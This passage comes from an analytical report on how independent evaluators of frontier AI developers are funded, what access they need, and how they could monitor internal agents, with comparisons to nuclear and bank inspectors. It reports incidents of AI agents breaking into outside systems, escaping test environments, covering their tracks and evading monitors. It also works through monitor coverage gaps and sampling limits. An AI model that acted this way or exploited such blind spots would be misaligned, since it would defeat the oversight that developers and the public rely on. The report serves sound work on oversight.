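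Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies went on choosing and paying their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed this.

### Six ways to support an AI evaluator

AI evaluators already rely on donations, free use of models, company fees and public money. They could also be paid by insurers or through a pooled levy (a charge on all developers that goes into one fund).

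| Support | Who can withdraw it | Who selects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Each donor | Donors decide which groups can operate, and the developer decides which to let in |
| Free computing and model access | The developer | The developer |
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled levy | No single developer, if the levy is compulsory | Whoever runs the fund |
| Government funding | Ministers or the legislature | A public agency, if it also has the power to require access |
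| Insurers | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurer | The insurer |

METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments, is the main example of the donation model. It lists more than a dozen funders, including foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint programme between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Having many donors protects an evaluator's independence better than having one, provided that no single donor gives most of the money.

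METR's *Why donate?* states that the organisation cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As worded, this rule doesn't cover former employees or the investors whose donations concern Bak-Coleman. METR could extend it to large shareholders, but would probably lose some donors.

Free computing is a form of payment, though part of it is unavoidable. An evaluator needn't pay to run the model it is testing, just as an accountant doesn't pay to look at a client's books. But METR also uses free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models) for its own research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them after a harsh report, METR would lose resources for unrelated work as well as access to the model. It could reduce this dependence by buying the tokens it uses for other work, or it could at least publish what they would have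 cost.

Evaluators that charge fees can grow quickly. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December its annualized sales exceeded $30 million (LMArena 2026). It works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it says AI developers use its evaluations to improve their models. A developer that pays to find its product's weaknesses has a reason to want accurate results, so fees do less harm in such testing. The incentive is different when the developer needs a report to reassure the public. An evaluator that sells private testing and also publishes rankings, as LMArena does, could lose testing fees over an unwelcome ranking.

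Anthropic pays Accenture's fees itself for now, but thinks the money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. A pool reduces the income an evaluator risks by offending any one company. Suppose six developers contribute equally to the $1 million fee, and only the one that received an unfavourable report might stop paying. The expected loss in the renewal example would fall from $1.9 million to about $320,000. If the law required all six to pay, this loss would disappear. A compulsory levy could also be very small, since 0.1% of $100 billion in spending on data centres and chips would raise $100 million. Developers should not run the fund, because even competing developers share an interest in lenient evaluators. A levy on spending would also give the fund a stake in the industry's growth, so evaluators' budgets should not shrink automatically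 when developers slow down.

Government money is the other source Anthropic suggested. METR already receives some, including a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Public funding removes the developer's hold over the evaluator's income but exposes the evaluator to politics. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may cut the budget of an agency that delays them. CNBC reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave the companies alone. An American evaluator with only federal funding would therefore have reason to worry about losing it.

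Governments could instead license private evaluators and let developers hire them. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed such a market in June 2025, and calls the licensed groups Independent Verification Organizations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could depend on the big developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence is weak protection against it. In Gujarat, the regulator certified every auditor and could revoke the certificate, yet auditors still filed false reports for the plants that chose and paid them. A licensing scheme would also need to control how evaluators are chosen and paid.

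An insurer that covered a developer's liability would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a better reason than the developer to pay for an honest evaluation. It could also charge a safer developer less. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses that lead to claims. An insurer has little reason to pay to study a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the insurer anyway, or harm for which no court would hold the developer liable. Developers could also shop for an insurer that asked fewer questions, as plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors.

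A company can still choose its evaluators when someone else pays them. Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside evaluators and decides who gets each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report from October 2026. METR was then the only group at the top level. It covers its own costs, but its work at Anthropic would lose most of its value if the company moved it down a level. Donations to AI evaluators have so far replaced only the companies' payments, whereas the researchers in Gujarat took both the payment and the choice of auditor away from the plants.

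### How much money evaluators have

The evaluator METR became much better funded in 2026. On August 14, its *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, to pay for work that includes testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for 2024. The two figures measure different things, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. For example, the $17 million from the Audacious Project, announced in October 2024, was more than METR's reported contributions for that year. Still, the new commitments are more than four times the amount that METR, in its November 2025 progress report, said it could use for its main lines of work in 2026.

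Two commercial evaluators, Vals AI and LMArena, raised a combined $190 million in two funding rounds, over two and a half times METR's commitments. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, CNBC reported. LMArena raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Both companies mainly measure how useful models are to customers, and businesses will pay for that information. There is much less commercial funding for tests of whether a model might escape its developer's control, because most of the people who would benefit from those tests are not paying customers.

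All these sums are small compared with the developers' own. CNBC noted that the leading companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's $71 million is less than 0.1% of what the industry has spent on data centres and chips.

METR may now be shorter of researchers than of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A levy could bring evaluators' salaries closer to what developers pay, but many of the people attracted by the higher salaries would come from the companies they would then evaluate. Training new evaluators would avoid that conflict of interest and give whoever assigns evaluators more than a few teams to choose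 from.

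## What an evaluator must be able to see and verify

A well-funded evaluator with no stake in the result can still miss a danger if the developer never shows it the evidence. How much the evaluator needs to see depends on the question it is trying to answer.

### A ladder of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the technical access that outside testers get or have asked for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the records and staff that an auditor might also need access to. Together, the two lists cover increasing levels of access, from the public model to conversations inside the company.

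| Access | A question it can answer | Why less access isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | What can a customer get the model to do today? | The developer's own description may be wrong or out of date |
| Version without refusals | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A model that refuses may or may not have the ability |
| Raw chain of thought | Did the model fail because it couldn't do the task or because it held back? | Both produce the same wrong answer |
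| Fine-tuning | Could further training bring out a hidden ability? | Testers may never find the right prompt |
| Output probabilities and internal activity | How likely is a very rare answer? | Testers would need too many attempts to see one |
| Checkpoints | When in training did a behaviour appear? | The finished model shows only the end result |
| Training data and code | Did training reward the behaviour? | Checkpoints show when a model changed, not why |
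| Monitoring records | What have the company's agents done in real work, and did anyone notice? | Tests use invented situations, which models often recognise |
| Internal messages | What did managers know when they approved a release? | Monitoring covers the agents, not the managers |
| Interviews | Do staff follow the written procedure? | People leave awkward facts out of writing |

Charnock and colleagues divide technical access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal activity. White-box access gives a full view of that activity and lets testers choose what further training should reward. Other researchers use these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token,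 in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box, so a list of what the testers could do is more informative than either label.

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the sampling a tester needs. Suppose a model would write one particular dangerous command once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who could only send prompts would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probability of each token in the command can multiply those probabilities to calculate how likely the command is, using a single pass through the model. This works only for wording that the tester specifies in advance, and most dangerous acts can take many forms.

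Training data matters most after something has gone wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports what METR proposed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the deepest investigations, METR suggested removing part of the data, training again and checking whether the behaviour changed. The result would be strong evidence about the cause, but only the developer is likely to have the computing power to retrain a frontier model.

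Developers don't have to grant these levels of access in this order. An interview reveals far less about how to copy a model than white-box access does, so a developer could reasonably allow interviews first. Thorough evaluation also takes time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

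### What *Frontier AI Auditing* would examine

AVERI launched in January 2026 with the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage wrote it with more than 40 others, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations could gain work if developers adopted the paper's proposals, although the paper states that contributors need not agree with all of it.

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean that outsiders check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

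The audit would cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- An auditor approves the main public model while an internal one with wider permissions goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
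- Each component is safe alone, but an agent that chains many steps together can still do harm.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the models and surrounding software, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and how the company makes decisions. They would examine the hardware because a large undisclosed training run would show up in chip use.

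### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how far a sceptical outsider can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, chains of thought, filters switched on and off, some documents and key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
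| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
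| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors could report that they found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, but they would take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that staff followed the release procedure, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

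At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will use every opportunity to cheat. Chips would produce hard-to-forge signed statements of their identity and configuration, and auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Separate teams with no shared suppliers or tools would check the same facts, other specialists would try to defeat the checks, and employees could earn a reward for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they expect governments would have to take part.

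They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, and all their later dates depend on prompt investment. Even AAL-1 matches the best current practice rather than the norm. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, fell well short of it.

Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. AAL-2 audits of five developers might therefore cost little more than $5 million in total. At that price, money is a much smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified people and the developers' reluctance to open their records.

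One exercise in 2026 gives some support to the claim that deeper access improves conclusions. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) later wrote that the breadth and depth of this access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed. That is METR's judgement of its own work, and no second team has repeated the exercise.

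### Reviewing a claim and verifying it

A reviewer assesses whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. To verify that conclusion, someone must also confirm that the evidence is true and that nothing important is missing.

METR carried out a review of the first kind in October 2025, when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied the evidence and the argument. METR read the unredacted text, asked for assurances about which models the report covered, and followed up in writing and in interviews. It agreed that the risk was very low. One of its questions also led Anthropic to notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

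But METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did, but a skilful liar could have given METR the same material as an honest company, and a company has more reason to mislead when the true answer would delay a valuable release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents show how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress.

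Independent access to data would reduce this dependence. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts at METR's request, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. An evaluator who could query the original database would not have to rely on the company's search.

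Random sampling can also catch deliberate omissions, but only if the evaluator samples from a complete list. If a company leaves 1% of its training runs out of its records, an evaluator who picks 300 runs at random from a complete list has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the omitted runs. Sampling from the company's own list would never find one, however large the sample. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

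Their main answer is to account for computing power. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, and its records explain 97% of their use over a month. The unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips running all month, which limits the size of any hidden training run on those machines. This method could miss someone disabling a safety feature or carrying a model out of the building on a USB stick, since neither requires a noticeable amount of computing power. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues would rely on protecting and rewarding employees who report them.

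An evaluator who can compare several kinds of evidence is harder to mislead. Suppose a checklist shows that the head of safety approved a model on Tuesday, but the server logs show staff using it on Monday. Internal messages might show who allowed the early use, and interviews might show whether this happened once or routinely. A company trying to deceive an evaluator who compares all four sources would have to falsify several records and prepare several people to tell the same story.

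Evaluators will still have to take the company's word for some facts. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement is better than silence because it commits the company to a claim that a leak could later disprove. It would be more valuable if a named executive signed it and false statements were penalized. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A refusal would then count against the company even if nobody learned what it had withheld.

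An honest company may also hand over false records without knowing it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as part of their critical security. Evaluators would therefore need to check that the agents under investigation could not have edited the records.

### What developers have to protect

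A developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Evaluators rarely need a copy, because they can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. But some deeper forms of access leak information about the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. They also warn that white-box access might let someone reconstruct internal parameters.

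Evaluators also produce dangerous material. Their notes may explain how to defeat a safety filter, and a transcript from a biological test may contain hazardous details. A tester with access to a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan an attack.

Monitoring records may contain customers' conversations and code, which raises privacy concerns. Privacy law restricts who can see some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. A developer that gave an evaluator access to everything could therefore break the law or its contracts.

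An evaluator who works with several competing developers learns which training methods succeed and which fail. Even without sharing any documents, the evaluator may reveal one company's discovery by asking a question at another.

Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up $600,000 in free credits from the models' developer. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a researcher had left a server containing the key exposed to the internet, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither incident compromised sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026).

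These incidents justify caution about giving evaluators files to take away. They are a weaker argument against letting evaluators look at files, particularly since at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues believe that safeguards can probably manage the risks. They add that companies already invite outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. But companies have mostly volunteered black-box access, and their willingness to grant it is little evidence about the drawbacks of opening training data or internal messages.

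### What each safeguard costs the evaluator

Developers can have evaluators work on company premises or company laptops, which makes it hard for them to copy anything. The evaluators then depend on the developer's tools and may have to ask permission to install their own. The developer's security staff may also see private test questions, which could then reach the people who train the models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests, which is hard to achieve on a laptop the company monitors.

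Accounts that expire and open only the files needed for a task limit the damage from a stolen password, but they also prevent an evaluator from rechecking a result months later. An evaluator who must justify each request for a file also has to tell the company what they suspect.

Vetting reduces the risk of a spy or a careless employee. METR (2026) checks the backgrounds and references of new staff and trains them individually, with mock questioning about secrets. Vetting also causes delays and leaves fewer people to choose from. If the developer does the vetting, it can use it to keep out an evaluator it dislikes.

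Separating teams limits how much any one person can leak. At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. This leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake in the analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further by giving different auditors different parts of a company, but seeing only one part makes the abstraction errors they warn against more likely. A lead auditor can combine the auditors' findings, but would then know enough to cause the most serious leak.

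Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say in public. METR's staff may comment on developers only from public information. Outside official communications, its policy also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company has a model close to performing a certain task. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal information. As a result, some of the best-informed people can tell the public little unless their organisation publishes a formal report.

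Secure computing environments might eventually reduce these drawbacks. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that works on data nobody outside it can read. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on the technique with Anthropic, describes it as a way for parties to use a model together without trusting each other with their secrets. It would hide the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that Anthropic did not offer to customers. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

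A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less. This cryptographic method lets a company prove a statement about its private data, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without showing the data. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. The evaluator must also choose the statement in advance, which suits checking a known rule much better than investigating why an agent misbehaved.

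## What full-time monitoring would watch, and what resident inspectors elsewhere show

Full-time monitoring would start during a model's training and continue after its release. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have kept inspectors on site for decades, and their record shows what permanent inspectors can do and how they fail.

### Harm before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing AI risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* covers misuse by a company's own staff and agents that act against their developer's intentions, both of which can happen before a model has any customers. The article recommends better monitoring of internal use, published rules for deciding when to build larger models, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

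The incidents of 2026 support this argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and hundreds of them eventually joined the attack, according to Business Standard. In its study of four developers' internal agents, METR documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported. Some agents escaped from closed test environments or tried to cover their tracks. Even a flawless test the week before release would have come too late to prevent any harm these agents had already done.

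Internal use is also far larger than any outside test. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once, or 720,000 agent-hours a day. If a tenth of them used an unreleased model for two months before outsiders tested it, the model would have run for 4.3 million agent-hours. A behaviour that appeared once per million hours would probably have occurred several times by then, but a few days of testing would be very unlikely to reveal it.

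Models can also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about grading and oversight. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved best when they thought they were being watched. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

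Release tests remain useful. They give every model the same tasks, which real work does not, and they address misuse by the public, which begins only at release. A developer waiting to release a model also has a strong reason to fix what testers find. Monitoring would add evidence from the months before and after the test.

### Records, triggers and alerts

A monitoring system needs a steady supply of records, rules for when to look closer, and people who can act on what they find. The table sketches one such system, with illustrative response times.

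| Record | What triggers a closer look | Who analyses it first | Who hears about it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Warnings of misbehaviour rise sharply, or training rewards concealment | Automated monitor, then safety staff | The head of the run and the evaluators, the same day |
| Checkpoints | A standard set of tests shows a new ability or a change in conduct | Evaluators | The head of safety, before training moves to its next stage |
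| Internal agent activity | An agent leaves its permitted network, deletes logs or uses an unapproved channel | Automated monitor, then staff on call | Someone with the power to stop the agent, within minutes |
| Incidents | An agent causes harm outside the company or tries to hide what it did | Company investigators and evaluators | Senior managers and anyone affected, within hours |
| Changes to safeguards | Staff plan to switch off a monitor or give agents wider permissions | Evaluators | The head of safety, before the change takes effect |

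Parts of this already exist. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, OpenAI tracks warnings of misbehaviour from step to step. It uses them to start investigations and decide whether to continue or modify the training.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which one of its agents used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Detection and the wait for review therefore took up only about a tenth of the total time. A faster monitor would have saved a few minutes, whereas giving the person on call authority to pause the run at once might have saved hours.

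A monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out could prevent some harm. In September 2026, Haskins, Saurous and colleagues described a basic monitor of this kind in METR's *Notes*, listing the claims that would have to hold for it to work and the gaps in the evidence for each. But every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so a developer might check only actions that are hard to reverse.

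Outside evaluators are poorly placed to shut down systems in an emergency. They may be asleep when an alert arrives, and stopping the wrong process could cause damage. The developer's staff should handle the first minutes, while evaluators receive the serious alerts at the same time, check how staff responded and look for alerts that should have come but didn't. The evaluators also need someone to turn to, such as the board or a regulator, if the head of safety ignores them.

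### What METR and Apollo propose to examine

In July 2026 METR proposed investigations that would begin with a serious incident. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether it deceived people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A second stage would trace the behaviour to its causes in training.

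In October, METR proposed that outside researchers assess alignment, control and the speed of AI research without waiting for a serious incident. Ideally, METR wanted them to have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically ...", as Mother Jones quoted it. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, so evaluators could run their own experiments instead of asking the company to.

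Apollo Research starts from claims about one danger, scheming against the developer. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo plans to assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

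The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a monitor screens n agent-hours and finds nothing, and would catch a share d of attempts. At 95% confidence, the rate of attempts is then below about

3 / (n × d)

This gives a limit of at most one attempt per 216,000 agent-hours for one day of 720,000 agent-hours and a monitor that catches 90% of attempts. If the monitor catches only 10%, the limit rises to one per 24,000. If nobody knows what share it catches, finding no attempts sets no limit on the rate.

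Both organisations ask for checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and want to run their own tests. METR's proposal is broader, covering many kinds of misbehaviour as well as how far AI is accelerating the developer's research. It could turn up a problem that nobody had thought to write a claim about. Apollo's design is easier to finish and report on because each claim needs an answer, but some answers can only be partial. For example, one bad reward in the training data would refute the first claim, but no amount of searching would fully confirm it.

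Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, prefers open inquiry for now. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should form hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence, as scientists do. Apollo's claims are more specific than the ones she criticises. A permanent team could both test a fixed list of claims at every stage and reserve some time to investigate whatever it finds in the records.

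### Six reviewers and 720,000 agent-hours

People can read only a tiny part of what agents do. If each of six reviewers could examine 50 agent-hours a day, spending less than ten minutes on each, together they would read 300 agent-hours, or one in every 2,400. No developer or evaluator has published an actual review rate, and it could be much lower for complicated work.

Now suppose that a dangerous behaviour is present in one of every 10,000 agent-hours. It would occur about 72 times a day, but the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one case is

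1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 agent-hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That would take 600 people one day or six people 100 days, and by the hundredth day the behaviour would have occurred about 7,200 times.

Choosing where to look helps far more than hiring a few extra people. Suppose all 72 cases occur in the 1% of agent-hours when agents can change training code or safeguards. The rate there is one in 100, so taking the same 300 readings from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Reviewers would still need to read some ordinary work, because an agent may behave worst where nobody expected it to have any power, and some agents have already broken out of the environments meant to contain them.

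Automated screening can cover everything, but at this scale even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A monitor that catches 90% of the 72 cases would find about 65. If it also flags 1% of harmless agent-hours, it would raise about 7,200 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The six reviewers can together check 300 alerts a day, so one day's alerts would take them more than three weeks. To keep up, they would need either a monitor that raises a false alarm no more than about once in 3,000 agent-hours or a reliable way to rank alerts by severity.

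Reviewers can count false alarms as they check alerts. Misses are much harder to count. If a monitor misses seven cases a day, or about one per 100,000 agent-hours, a random sample of 300 unflagged hours has only a 0.3% chance of including one. The practical alternative is to plant misbehaviour and measure how much the monitor catches. If it catches 90 of 100 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points, but that estimate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers planted. Testers need to keep inventing new kinds and keep them out of the agents' training data.

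Research that predates the agents of 2026 suggests that evading monitors is difficult but possible. Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa found in August 2025 that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to do it, according to METR's *Notes*. In October 2025, Cheng, Kwa and Neev Parikh found that monitors detected hidden tasks more easily when those tasks were harder.

A monitor also misses any traffic it doesn't receive. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents using GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour it sees would catch between 68% and 85% of all misbehaviour. An agent trying to avoid detection would favour the uncovered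 traffic, so even 68% is optimistic.

AI can also help investigate the alerts, though in the Hugging Face inquiry AI analysts often missed key details or were overconfident. Evaluators would need to recheck a random share of the AI analysts' work. They should also use models from more than one developer where security allows. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same cases.

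### Nuclear resident inspectors

Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation draws on the example of resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its resident programme in the late 1970s and has long assigned at least two inspectors to each site. They watch daily operations, read maintenance records and talk to staff. Specialists from regional offices join them for larger inspections. Inspectors can normally stay at one site for at most seven years, and the NRC restricts its employees' ownership of shares in the companies it regulates.

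Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require the plant to give these inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can report a serious problem to the NRC, which can impose a fine or order the reactor to shut down, so they don't have to persuade the owner to fix it.

Even so, residents missed one of the worst safety failures at an American reactor. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion but didn't, because the NRC's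 inspections and assessments of the operator had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

The NRC's inspector general also found a failure at headquarters. In late 2001, staff there considered ordering an early shutdown to look for cracks, but they let the plant run until February 2002. The inspector general concluded that they did so largely to reduce the financial cost to the owner. Rotating the inspectors at the plant could not have prevented this, because the people who gave way to the company's interests worked at headquarters.

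### Examiners inside banks

According to UA.News, Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. Examiners can demand any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The OCC can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. It usually moves each team's head to another bank after about five years.

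The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee reported the following year that the trading unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank's routine reports to the OCC disclosed these breaches, but the examiners did not follow them up. They also missed that the bank had left the unit's results out of some of its reports. The OCC had the warning signs and the power to act, but no rule required anyone there to respond to a breach or a missing report.

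Supervisors can also recognise a problem and still act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

The clearest individual case of a possible conflict is at Riggs Bank in Washington, where the OCC's lead examiner supervised the bank for about four years and then took a job with it in 2002. A Senate subcommittee investigating the bank's weak controls on money laundering reported in 2004 that he seemed to have become more of an advocate for Riggs than an independent regulator. Congress responded by barring senior examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they had recently supervised.

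Regulators call this danger capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the company they supervise or to see events as its managers do. It can happen without a bribe or a job offer. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described a culture of deference to the banks, and one manager recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks. If capture typically happens that fast, moving supervisors every five or seven years is far too late to prevent it.

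*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors, whom a rule required to take turns examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The study linked the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources, but found no support for the idea that hopes of a job at a bank explained it. The study covered ordinary examinations of many banks, so it cannot rule out cases like Riggs, but it suggests that an evaluator's employer and budget may matter more than the individual's career plans.

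### A guest with no power to enforce

The legal position of a voluntary embedded evaluator is much weaker than that of either kind of inspector.

| | Nuclear resident | Bank examiner | Voluntary embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal regulation | Federal law | The developer's invitation |
| What to check against | Licence and safety rules | Banking law and accounting standards | Mostly the developer's own policies |
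| Power after a bad finding | Agency can fine or shut down the plant | Agency can fine the bank or remove executives | Persuasion and, where the agreement allows, publication |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No | No | Yes, subject to any contract |

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the banking comparison works against Anthropic, which has given six METR researchers employee-level access. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

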